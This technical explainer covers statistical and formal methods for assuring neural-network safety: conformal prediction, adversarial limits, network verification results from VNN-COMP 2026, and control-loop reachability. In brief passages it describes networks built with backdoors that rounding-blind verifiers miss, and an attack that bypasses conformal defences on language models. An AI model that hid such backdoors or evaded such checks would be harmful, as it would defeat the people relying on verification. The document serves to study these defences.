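The derivation is short, and *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) sets it out in the same steps. Rank all $n+1$ scores from smallest to largest, breaking ties at random. Because every order is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$, and its chance of being among the $k$ smallest is $k/(n+1)$. To cover the new score with probability at least $1-\alpha$, choose

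$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up, and let $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest calibration score. Then

$$\Pr(s_{n+1} \le \hat q) \ \ge\ \frac{k}{n+1} \ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

With 999 calibration images and $\alpha = 0.01$, $k$ is exactly 990. If the 990th smallest overestimate is 2 metres, the network will overestimate the next distance by at most 2 metres with probability at least 99%. The derivation doesn't depend on how the network works or how good it is, but a poor network gets a larger bound.

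If no two scores are equal, *Flexible Conformal Highest Predictive Conditional Density Sets* (2024) shows that the coverage is also at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$, which is close to the target when $n$ is large. But with 999 calibration images, a finite bound can guarantee at most 99.9% coverage, using the largest error among them. For 99.99%, the formula gives $k = 1000$, but there are only 999 scores, so the only valid bound is infinite and the prediction excludes no distance. Guaranteeing a one-in-a-billion chance of a miss would take about a billion calibration images, so conformal prediction doesn't avoid the limit on testing either.

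### What the average hides

The 99% is marginal, meaning it is an average over both the calibration sets the engineers might have collected and the cases the car might meet. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) stresses that the probability is not conditional on a particular calibration set or a particular case.

The engineers have only one calibration set, and it may happen to contain few large errors. If the images are independent draws, the bound covers less than 99% of future cases whenever fewer than 10 of the 999 calibration errors exceed the true 99% point of the error distribution, which happens about 46% of the time. To have 99% confidence that their bound covers at least 99% of cases, the engineers should use the 997th smallest error instead of the 990th. This makes the bound somewhat larger, but the claim then has the same two-part form as the failure-free bound.

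An average can also hide a dangerous group of cases. If 5% of images come from night driving, the network could stay within its bound on every daytime image but only 80% of night images, and the total would still be 99%. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for a vehicle at a junction, where turning left or right meets the safety requirement but driving straight on violates it. A single prediction interval for all three manoeuvres would be too wide to be informative, and good predictions for common manoeuvres can compensate for bad ones on a rare manoeuvre.

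Their remedy is to calibrate each manoeuvre separately, using trajectories labelled with the manoeuvre. The same approach would work for night driving, but each group needs enough data of its own. A finite 99% bound needs at least 99 images, and only about 50 of the 999 would show night scenes. The remedy also covers only groups defined in advance, and no conformal method can in general guarantee coverage for each exact input.

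### The scenario approach

Engineers often use data to choose a design as well as to test it, and a design tuned to a sample naturally does well on that sample. The scenario approach corrects for this. Suppose a designer wants a safety margin that works for every possible drive. That is infinitely many constraints, so the designer samples $N$ drives and picks the smallest margin that works for all of them. If the problem is convex (roughly, any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable) and the design has $d$ adjustable numbers, the chance that it fails on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of new drives is at most

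$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}$$

With one adjustable number, this is $(1-\epsilon)^N$, the probability from the failure-free bound. So 459 sampled drives are enough to choose the margin and claim, with 99% confidence, that it fails on at most 1% of drives. With two adjustable numbers, the designer needs about 660. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* that researchers have used the approach to fit boxes and ellipsoids around sampled states of a system, and that some have extended it to non-convex shapes.

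### When conditions change

All these bounds concern the distribution that produced the sample. If a fraction $\pi$ of real cases comes from conditions that the sample didn't contain, the overall failure rate can be as high as

$$(1-\pi)\,p+\pi$$

An unforeseen condition that occurs in one drive out of ten thousand hardly affects a failure rate $p$ of 1%, but it could raise a rate of one in a billion by a factor of 100,000. To claim an extremely low failure rate, engineers must know the operating conditions just as precisely, which is harder than collecting the test hours.

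A monitor can check for such a shift. For each new case it computes a p-value, essentially the rank of the new score among the earlier ones, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Under exchangeability these values are independent and evenly spread, so a long run of values near one end is evidence that conditions have changed. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) points out that a drastic change might still leave the p-values evenly spread. For example, suppose the score is the size of the error regardless of sign, and a new camera turns underestimates into overestimates of the same size. The monitor would not detect this change. The bound on error size would still hold, but any other estimate that relied on the old data, such as how often the car brakes late, could be badly wrong.

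### When an attacker picks the case

A statistical guarantee arguably fails against an attacker, who looks for the places where the network is weak, unlike weather, which changes without regard to them.

1. The tests limit the failure rate for cases that come from $D$.
2. A low failure rate is compatible with the existence of failing cases.
3. The attacker can find a failing case, by studying the system or by trying inputs on a copy.
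4. The attacker can deliver that case to the real system.
5. The system therefore receives a case that the attacker chose instead of a random draw from $D$, and its chance of failing can be close to 1 whatever the tests found.

The first two premises follow from the form of the guarantee. The third is often easy to satisfy. If one random case in a million fails, an attacker who can simulate a thousand cases a second should find a failure in about 17 minutes. If one in a billion fails, the search should take about 12 days, and an attacker who knows the network's weights can usually search far more efficiently than at random. Defenders can more easily prevent the fourth premise from holding. An attacker may know of an image that fools the car but have no way to put it in front of the camera, and the attacker model has to include such limits.

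A tester could include attacks in the sample by running the hospital's agent against last year's malware and measuring how often it misses an infection. That rate is valid for attackers who behave like last year's, but an adaptive attacker modifies a program until the agent misses it and only then releases it. *Science of Safe AI* likewise notes that AI systems can often fail on unseen attacks even if they perform well on known ones.

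Statistical methods still work when the defender supplies the randomness after the attacker has committed to an input. Randomized smoothing relies on this when it certifies a classifier by taking the majority answer over many randomly altered copies of the input.

### Whether robust and online methods repair the gap

Two families of conformal methods are meant to cope with attacks. The first, robust conformal prediction, replaces each calibration score with the worst score an attacker could cause:

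$$\bar s_i = \max_{x' \in \mathcal{N}(x_i)} s(x')$$

where $\mathcal{N}(x_i)$ is again the set of altered images that the claim covers. The rank argument works as before, because the worst scores are exchangeable whenever the original cases are. The resulting bound holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$ for every permitted alteration of the next image, even if the attacker sees everything.

This does fix the problem, but only by relying on a formal guarantee. Showing that a value is the maximum, or a safe upper limit on it, requires a claim about every member of $\mathcal{N}(x_i)$, which sampling cannot establish. If engineers calibrate with the strongest attack they know, the bound covers only attackers who do no better. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) finds that coverage under attack changes steadily with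 the strength of the attack used in calibration. A suitable calibration attack can keep coverage near its target over a range of real attack strengths, but someone has to choose that range. The guarantee also still requires the original image to be a random draw, so it does not cover an attacker who chooses where and when the car meets an obstacle.

Attackers can also bypass the set $\mathcal{N}$. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes an attack on language models that leaves the input untouched and acts on the communication channel, where defences against altered inputs cannot detect it. An attacker can also do harm while the bound still holds. The attack in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) aims to make the prediction set as large as possible, without knowing what coverage the defender chose. For example, a car might correctly predict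 that an obstacle is between 5 and 80 metres away, but that range is so wide that the car's only good option is to stop.

The second family, online conformal prediction, makes no assumption about where cases come from. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) notes that a malicious adversary may even choose them. In the original algorithm, by Gibbs and Candès, the system learns the true answer after each prediction and adjusts its target error rate $\alpha_t$:

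$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the last bound missed and 0 if it held, and $\gamma$ is a step size. A miss makes the next bound wider, and a success makes it slightly narrower. Once $\alpha_t$ reaches zero, the system predicts "any distance", which cannot miss. Adding up the adjustments shows that the number of misses cannot far exceed the target. With $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and the starting value all set to 0.01, there are at most 102 misses in 10,000 cases, whatever the attacker does.

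But the attacker decides when the misses happen. Suppose the attacker leaves the first 5,000 images alone and every bound holds. The algorithm will have raised its target error rate from 1% to 51%, and each miss lowers it by only about one percentage point, so the attacker can now force about 50 misses in a row. At ten images a second, the car has no valid distance bound for five seconds, during which it travels 100 metres at its original speed. The long-run average error rate is still as promised, but guaranteeing an average is wrong for a system that one bad stretch can destroy. It suits losses that add up gradually, such as an analyst's time spent on false alarms. The algorithm also needs the true answer after each case, which the hospital's agent may never get for an infection it missed.

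### From most of the probability to nearly every state

In a simulation, engineers choose the distribution themselves, but even a large number of samples can't guarantee a claim about every case. To estimate a reachable set, meaning all the states a system can get to from given starting states, engineers can pick starting states at random, simulate each one, and draw a shape around the endpoints. Scenario and conformal methods can then show that the shape captures, say, 99.9% of the probability. The missing 0.1% could still be a narrow branch of trajectories that hits a wall.

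Liu and colleagues worked out when this cannot happen. They place three conditions on the system:

- The set of starting states has no thin spikes. Every point in it lies inside some ball of a fixed radius $r_0$ that fits entirely within the set.
- The dynamics are Lipschitz with constant $L$, so two trajectories that start close together are at most $e^{LT}$ times as far apart after time $T$.
- The sampling doesn't neglect any region. Its density is everywhere at least a fraction $\rho$ of the uniform density.

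Let $n$ be the number of state variables and $R$ the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. Under these conditions, a ball of radius $r$ around any reachable state has probability at least

$$\rho\left(\frac{r}{2Re^{LT}}\right)^n$$

provided $r$ is not too large. An estimate that misses less probability than this cannot miss a whole ball, so every reachable state lies within $r$ of the estimate. Engineers can then enlarge the estimate by $r$ in every direction and check that it avoids the wall. The conclusion covers every starting state, including one that an attacker picks, and only the confidence level remains statistical.

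The exponent causes the difficulty. The table evaluates the formulas of Liu and colleagues at the round values $R=1$, $r=0.1$, $r_0=0.25$ and $LT=1$, with uniform sampling and 99% confidence. The third column gives a number of samples too small for any method to succeed on every system in the class, and the fourth gives a number that is always enough.

| State variables | Probability the estimate may miss | Too few samples | Enough samples |
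|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 in 10,000 | 360 | 180,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 9 million | 67,000 | 3.7 billion |
| 6 | 4 in 100 billion | 12 million | 61 trillion |
| 8 | 1 in 76 trillion | 2.3 billion | $9\times10^{17}$ |

Even with two variables, such as the car's distance and speed, capturing 99.9% of the probability is not enough. The gap between the last two columns widens quickly, so the theorems are a better guide to the trend than to the exact number of samples. The lower limit applies to the worst system in the class, and a particular system may need far fewer samples.

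Liu and colleagues found the same trend in simulations of a robot arm. Based on the slopes they report, halving the error takes about 12 times as many samples for a two-link arm, which has four state variables, and about 65 times as many for a four-link arm, which has eight. Searching for informative starting states instead of picking them at random reduced these factors to about 7 and 23, but they still grew with dimension. Their lower limit assumes independent samples, so it doesn't apply to the search method.

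The result covers only states at one chosen time $T$, so it doesn't rule out a collision before then. It also requires the starting state to fully determine the system's behaviour. A car with a fixed controller meets this requirement, but not if an attacker keeps manipulating its sensor during the drive, because each sequence of false readings produces a different set of endpoints.

Finally, $L$ must be known. Liu and colleagues note that when a neural network is part of the loop, reliable upper bounds on $L$ can require a lot of computation or be much too high, while estimates from samples may be too low. If the true value of $LT$ is 2 rather than 1, the number of samples guaranteed to be enough for eight variables rises more than 3,000-fold. Samples alone cannot rule out such an underestimate, so the claim about every state depends on a proof about the network.

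## Proving properties of a neural network on its own

Network verification is the task of proving that a neural network's output meets a condition for every input in a given set, or else finding an input for which it doesn't. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the task as

$$\text{for all } x \in \mathbb{R}^m:\quad P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

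Here $f$ is the network and $m is the number of values in its input. The condition $P$ defines the set of inputs to check, and $Q$ is the condition their outputs must meet. A counterexample is an input that satisfies $P$ but whose output violates $Q$. A verifier finds a counterexample, proves that none exists, or returns "unknown". For local robustness, $P$ keeps each pixel close to its value in one photograph, and $Q$ requires the label to stay the same.

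The established aviation example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) used 45 of its networks as a benchmark. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five measurements of an encounter, covering the distance to the other aircraft, angles and speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Property 3 requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A proof of this property covers every encounter within the input ranges it specifies, not just small changes to one recorded encounter.

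### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Most networks that researchers verify use the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x). A ReLU neuron is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs its input unchanged. Once the on/off state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly search it for a counterexample. However, 300 neurons have $2^{300}$ combinations of states, or about $2\times10^{90}$.

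Cordeiro and colleagues cite proofs that the verification problem is NP-complete even for simple networks. This means that a verifier that was fast on every network and property could also quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. One of them is deciding whether a logical formula can be true, and a small construction shows the connection. Let each variable of the formula be a network input between 0 and 1. The expression

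$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$$

is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be zero leaves only "false" and "true". The clause "a or not b or c" becomes $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-c)$, which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. An input that makes every clause equal 1 exists exactly when the formula can be true. The competition includes 100 networks that encode formulas in a similar way.

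NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out fast verification of a particular network. It also doesn't rule out a fast verifier that sometimes reports "unknown". The first attempts to verify the ACAS Xu networks took between seconds and days per property, and some never finished. In a 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds each, and the winner usually needed less than three seconds. The tools proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, so even these heavily studied networks lack some of the properties that engineers wanted.

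Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a proof that no counterexample exists may have to be extremely long.

### One neuron by hand

The main verification methods all work on a network with a single neuron:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \frac{x}{2}, \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

The output $y$ is $-x/2$ for negative $x$ and $x/2$ for positive $x$, so its true range is 0 to 0.5. Suppose $y$ must never fall below −0.1.

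Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, finds a range for each part and adds the ranges. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and $-x/2$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so $y$ lies between −0.5 and 1.5. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the requirement. For $y$ to reach −0.5, ReLU(x) would have to be 0 while $x$ was 1, which is impossible. Interval arithmetic includes this case because it bounds each part separately, even though both depend on the same $x$.

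Linear bounds preserve that dependence. On this range, ReLU(x) lies below the line $(x+1)/2$ and above the line $\alpha x$, for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Subtracting $x/2$ from both lines gives

$$\left(\alpha-\tfrac12\right)x \ \le\ y\ \le\ \tfrac12$$

The upper bound is now exact. At the worst $x$, the lower bound is $-|\alpha-\tfrac12|$. With $\alpha = 0$ it is −0.5, which is still too low to prove the requirement, but with $\alpha = \tfrac12$ it is 0, which is exact and proves it.

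A method called α-CROWN finds good slopes automatically. It calculates how the lower bound responds to a small change in each slope, adjusts the slopes to raise the bound, and repeats. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping early may leave the bound loose but cannot make it invalid.

In a deeper network, bound propagation applies the same replacement layer by layer, starting from the output. It replaces each ReLU with its lower or upper line, depending on the sign of the coefficient in front of it, until only a linear function of the inputs is left. If each input $x_i$ may differ from a central value $c_i$ by at most $\varepsilon$, the smallest value of that function is

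$$b + \sum_i a_i c_i - \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|$$

where the $a_i$ are its coefficients and $b$ is its constant term. If a neuron's input can't change sign anywhere in the region, its ReLU is already linear there and the replacement loses nothing. The other neurons are uncertain, and each may loosen the bound. In a large network, even the best slopes may leave it too loose.

Branch-and-bound then splits the problem into cases. In the example, splitting at $x=0$ gives $y=-x/2$ on one side and $y=x/2$ on the other, each with an exact range of 0 to 0.5. The verifier bounds each case, discards the ones it has proved and splits the rest again. With $k$ uncertain neurons there can be $2^k$ cases, which is how the worst-case difficulty arises in practice.

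For a neuron deep inside a network, the condition "this neuron is off" rarely corresponds to a simple range of inputs, so the verifier can't just shorten the range. The method β-CROWN adds the condition to the bound instead. Suppose the neuron in the example is off, so that $x\le0$ and $y=-x/2$, but the verifier still takes the minimum over the whole range from −1 to 1. The result is −0.5. For any multiplier $\beta\ge0$, however, $\beta x$ is at most zero in this case, and therefore

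$$y \ \ge\ -\frac{x}{2}+\beta x \ =\ \left(\beta-\tfrac12\right)x$$

With $\beta=\tfrac12$, the lower bound is 0. The competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, optimizes the slopes and the multipliers and runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU).

### Solvers and training for verifiability

Another approach is to give the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer solver handles linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a neuron with input $x$ between $l<0$ and $u>0$ and output $z$, four inequalities are enough:

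$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge x,\qquad z\le u\,s,\qquad z\le x-l(1-s),\qquad s\in\{0,1\}$$

If $s=0$, the constraints force $z=0$ and $x\le0$, and if $s=1$, they force $z=x\ge0$. This describes the neuron exactly, but the solver may have to try a huge number of combinations of the $s$ variables. α,β-CROWN uses such a solver only for smaller networks, and it uses bound propagation to compute tight values for $l$ and $u$.

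NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses a technique from logic solvers. When a set of on/off choices leads to a contradiction, it records that set and skips every later case that contains it. Like branch-and-bound, it uses approximate bounds to detect contradictions, so the two methods differ only in emphasis.

Engineers can also train the network to be easier to verify. Certified training reduces the error on each training image, as ordinary training does, but also reduces an upper bound on the error over all permitted alterations of that image. Developers often calculate this bound with interval arithmetic because it takes little computation, and the training moves the weights towards values for which such bounds are tight.

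This usually lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved it both correct and robust on 66.0% when each colour value could change by up to 2 of 255 brightness steps. For a network trained for changes of up to 8 steps, the corresponding figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

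A wider version of the first network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the share of images on which it was proved robust fell to 60.3%. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. The wider network is the better of the two if it is robust on most of those images, but current verifiers can't determine whether it is.

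### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP's organizers run every tool themselves, on rented machines of equal cost. In 2026 they tested 13 tools on 30 benchmarks, 24 of them in the main track. The benchmarks contained 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Their applications included aircraft advisories, power grids and malware detection. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150 and a timeout scores zero. The organizers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, so the maximum score for the main track is 2,400.

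| Tool | Approach | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with branch-and-bound | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | mixture of bounds, solvers and branch-and-bound | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | propagates sets of values through the layers | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | logic-solver search with approximate bounds | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
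| SuperSimple | linear bounds with optimized slopes, no splitting | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| SobolBox | sampling and optimization | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |

The winner settled 94% of the 3,373 main-track instances. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic baseline tool, shows how much of this performance depends on splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. The comparison is rough because SuperSimple ran without a GPU, but it suggests that a quick search finds most of the existing counterexamples, while proofs require more sophisticated methods.

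The penalty for wrong answers affected the ranking. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones, for a total of −3,270 points, which was scored as zero. Without its penalties there and on one other benchmark, it would have finished third. The penalty is still mild by the standards of safety work. A tool that has failed to settle an instance gains points on average by guessing if fewer than one in 16 guesses are wrong, but an aircraft manufacturer couldn't accept an error rate anywhere near that high.

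In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks under the same points system. α,β-CROWN also won that year, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The change in scores doesn't measure progress, because both the benchmarks and the competitors changed. They list benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year among their ideas for the future.

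The most surprising newcomer was Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It came within 3% of the winner's score, and the organizers found no wrong answers.

### How large a network, and how large a region

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties, including some that let every pixel value change. The winner's results on six benchmarks show that the size of the input region matters at least as much as the size of the network.

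| Benchmark | Parameters | What one proof covers | Proved | False | Unsettled or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | ranges of distance, angle and speed | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Indoor objects | up to 7.4 million | tiny movements of a camera | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | altered versions of one photograph | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | up to 76,000 | one photograph, 1 brightness step per colour value | 123 | 0 | 77 |
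| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | one photograph, 1 to 15 brightness steps | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | a box around paraphrases of one sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |

The camera movements in the indoor benchmark are of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers that distance in half a millionth of a second. On traffic signs, no tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties, and at least 36 of them were false, even though the three networks recognized between 82% and 96% of German signs. These networks round most of their weights to +1 or −1 to save computing power, so the result may not apply to ordinary networks.

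VGG-16 is comparable in parameter count to many perception networks in use, but the tasks covered by the proofs are much further from practice. The competition's object detector takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, while a full high-definition frame has 767 times as many pixels. The detector's designers also replaced most of the original detector with a much smaller network.

Language models are even further out of reach. The competition's benchmark of vision transformers, which are related to language models, uses networks with two or three layers and up to 76,000 parameters. A benchmark of image generators, some of which also contain transformers, has networks with up to 68 million parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion, more than 2,500 times as many as the largest of those image generators.

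The sentence classifiers are also much smaller than language models. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only the small network that uses those numbers to decide, for example, whether the sentence asks if the user is talking to a robot. A proof covers every point in a box around the known paraphrases. Most of those points correspond to no sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

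Putting a generator in front of the network can let verification cover a more useful set of images. In another benchmark, a generator takes a distance and four other numbers that vary the scene, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats both as a single network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12.

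For the braking car, this is closer to the necessary error bound than robustness around individual photographs is. The engineers would have to use the car's own perception network and make the new assumption that the generator can produce every image the real camera might deliver.

### When a proof is wrong

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In 32-bit floating point, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. If the subtraction comes first, the answer is 1. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a method by Jia and Rinard that looks for inputs whose rounded output violates a property proved in exact arithmetic. They also describe networks that Zombori and colleagues built with backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores rounding. A supplier could therefore hide a defect in a network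 that passes verification.

Rounding also depends on the order of operations, which may change with the hardware or the software library. Verifiers usually work on a copy of the network in the ONNX exchange format, which doesn't specify that order. ONNX also doesn't define all its operations mathematically, and the conversion from the original network is largely manual and unverified. Some tools account for rounding. PyRAT's developers claim that its results hold for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. The claim doesn't cover GPU runs, and they entered PyRAT in the 2026 competition on a machine with a GPU. Networks that use only integers avoid much of the problem but need different verification methods.

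Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by up to a small tolerance. For example, the one-neuron network satisfies the property that $y$ never exceeds 0.5. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit $x=1.0001$, for which $y$ is 0.50005, and the organizers would have had to accept both this counterexample and another tool's correct proof.

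Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy its conditions exactly, and the organizers recalculate the output with one fixed version of the software. If the recalculated output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts as evidence against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the recalculation itself involves rounding.

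Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer in the main track, although the published counts don't separate false proofs from missing or invalid counterexamples. Most of the 955 wrong answers from the tool Agate seem to be invalid counterexamples, since its developer traced its poor results partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Two benchmarks were built to expose mistakes. One consists of the networks that encode logical formulas, for which the designer knew the correct answers in advance. The other contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods, and it produced the winner's only wrong answer.

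On other benchmarks, a false proof may go unnoticed, because the organizers penalize it only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called Act reported proofs of all 200 properties, taking about a second for each. The next best tool reported 123. Act may have a much better method, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark had also removed the instances for which they could find counterexamples. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers, so Act's perfect score is weak evidence that its proofs are correct.

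A tool can score well without attempting proofs. SobolBox got full marks on two benchmarks, but it declares a property true if sampling and optimization find no violation, a method its developer describes as unsound. Two tools from Vanderbilt University, NNV and n2v, have a mode based on conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Anyone who receives a "verified" result should therefore ask which mode produced it.

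### Proof logs

To guard against bugs in the verifier, developers can have it write down its proof so that a simpler program can check it. For the one-neuron example, this log might contain a proof that $y$ never falls below −0.1, which starts by assuming that some input gives $y\le-0.1$ and then derives a contradiction in each case.

- If the neuron is off, then $x\le0$ and $y+x/2=0$. Adding $y\le-0.1$ to half of $x\le0$ gives $y+x/2\le-0.1$, and so $0\le-0.1$.
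- If the neuron is on, then $x\ge0$ and $y-x/2=0$. Adding $y\le-0.1$ to half of $-x\le0$ gives $y-x/2\le-0.1$, and again $0\le-0.1$.

The log only needs to record the split and the multipliers, which are 1 and ½ in both cases. A checker does the additions and confirms that the two cases cover every input. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers, so a correct checker will reject a false proof even if a bug in the search produced it. This is especially important for a tool like Vibecheck, because an AI system wrote most of its code. However, the log grows with the number of cases.

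Marabou, a verifier that didn't take part in the 2026 competition, can produce proof logs. Its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it also has rounding problems. Researchers have written another checker in Imandra, a language that lets them prove the checker itself correct. This checker uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower. In a comparison by Cordeiro and colleagues, α,β-CROWN didn't offer proof logs. VNN-COMP doesn't require them, though Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal.

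A log that passes an exact check proves the property only for the ONNX copy of the network in exact arithmetic. In the earlier implication, this makes the abstract guarantee $\hat{G}$ more trustworthy, but the conversion, the rounding and the deployed hardware remain part of the assumption $A$. Engineers can reduce how much they must assume about these by proving a slightly stronger property than they need, such as $y\ge0.001$ instead of $y\ge0$, and showing separately that the deployed network's output never differs from the exact one by more than 0.001.

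## Proving that the whole control loop stays safe

A proof about a neural network covers a single pass from input to output. In a control loop, each output affects the next input through the physical process being controlled, called the plant. Errors can therefore build up even if every output stays within its proven bounds.

Take a plant with one state variable $x$, which the controller should hold near zero. Suppose a verifier has proved that a network's command $u$ is always within 0.1 of $-0.3x$. If the plant follows $x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k)$, the loop as a whole follows

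$$x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + d(k), \qquad |d(k)| \le 0.1$$

where $d$ is the network's deviation from $-0.3x$. Starting from zero, $x$ never gets past 1. Now install the same network in a plant that multiplies $x$ by 1.4 instead of 1.2. The loop becomes $x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + d(k)$, and if $d$ is 0.1 at every step, $x$ exceeds 116 after 50 steps. The network and its proof are the same in both cases, so a safety proof has to include the plant.

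The two main methods are reachability analysis, which encloses all the states the loop can reach within a limited time, and finding an invariant, which is a set of states the loop can never leave.

### Enclosing every state, step by step

A reachability tool starts with the set of all permitted starting states. It bounds the network's commands over that set, using bound propagation or a similar method, and then calculates which states the plant can reach during one control period under any of those commands. The result is the starting set for the next period. Exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so the tool replaces each one with a simpler set that contains it. If these enclosures never contain an unsafe state, the system is safe for the whole time span examined. If one does, the true system may still be safe, and the tool has to report "unknown" unless it can find an actual violation.

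The enclosures can grow much faster than the true sets. Suppose $x$ in the first loop lies between −1 and 1, and the tool stores only ranges. The command then lies between −0.4 and 0.4, and $1.2x$ lies between −1.2 and 1.2. The tool adds these ranges and gets −1.6 to 1.6 for the next $x$. The true $x$ can't leave the range −1 to 1, because a large positive $x$ always comes with a negative command. Interval arithmetic lost the same kind of connection in the one-neuron example, but here the excess carries over into the next step's starting set. After ten steps the calculated range is −69 to 69.

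Rotation causes a similar problem, known as wrapping. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides $\sqrt2$ times as long. After eight such turns the square is back in its original position, but a tool that draws a new box around the previous one after every turn ends up with a box whose sides are 16 times as long as the square's.

Better ways of describing sets reduce both effects. A zonotope is a set of the form

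$$\{\,c + \lambda_1 g_1 + \dots + \lambda_p g_p \;:\; -1 \le \lambda_i \le 1\,\}$$

with a centre $c$ and directions $g_1, \dots, g_p$. To rotate or stretch it, a tool only has to transform $c$ and the directions, which adds no error. Curved functions such as sines do add error, and the tool covers this error with extra directions. It must occasionally merge directions to keep their number manageable, which makes the set larger. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of the $\lambda_i$, so they can describe sets with curved sides.

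A Taylor model instead expresses each state variable as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small interval that contains the error. For example, when $x$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, $\sin x$ is $x - x^3/6$ with an error of at most 0.0003. Because all the variables are written in terms of the same starting state, the tool can still cancel terms several steps later.

When the enclosure is still too large, the tool can split the starting set and analyse each piece separately. Replacing a smooth curve with a straight line causes an error roughly proportional to the square of the piece's width, so halving the width cuts the error to about a quarter. But halving the width in each of $n$ variables produces $2^n$ pieces.

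Faster control usually makes the controller better but the analysis harder. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) explains that more control steps fit into the same period, and each adds its own approximation error. For example, a tool might round the set of possible positions outwards to whole cells 1 metre wide after every step. If an object starts somewhere in the first cell and moves 0.1 metres per step, it may have crossed into the second cell after one step, so the tool includes both cells. Each further step adds another cell, so after ten steps the tool includes eleven cells, although the object has moved only 1 metre.

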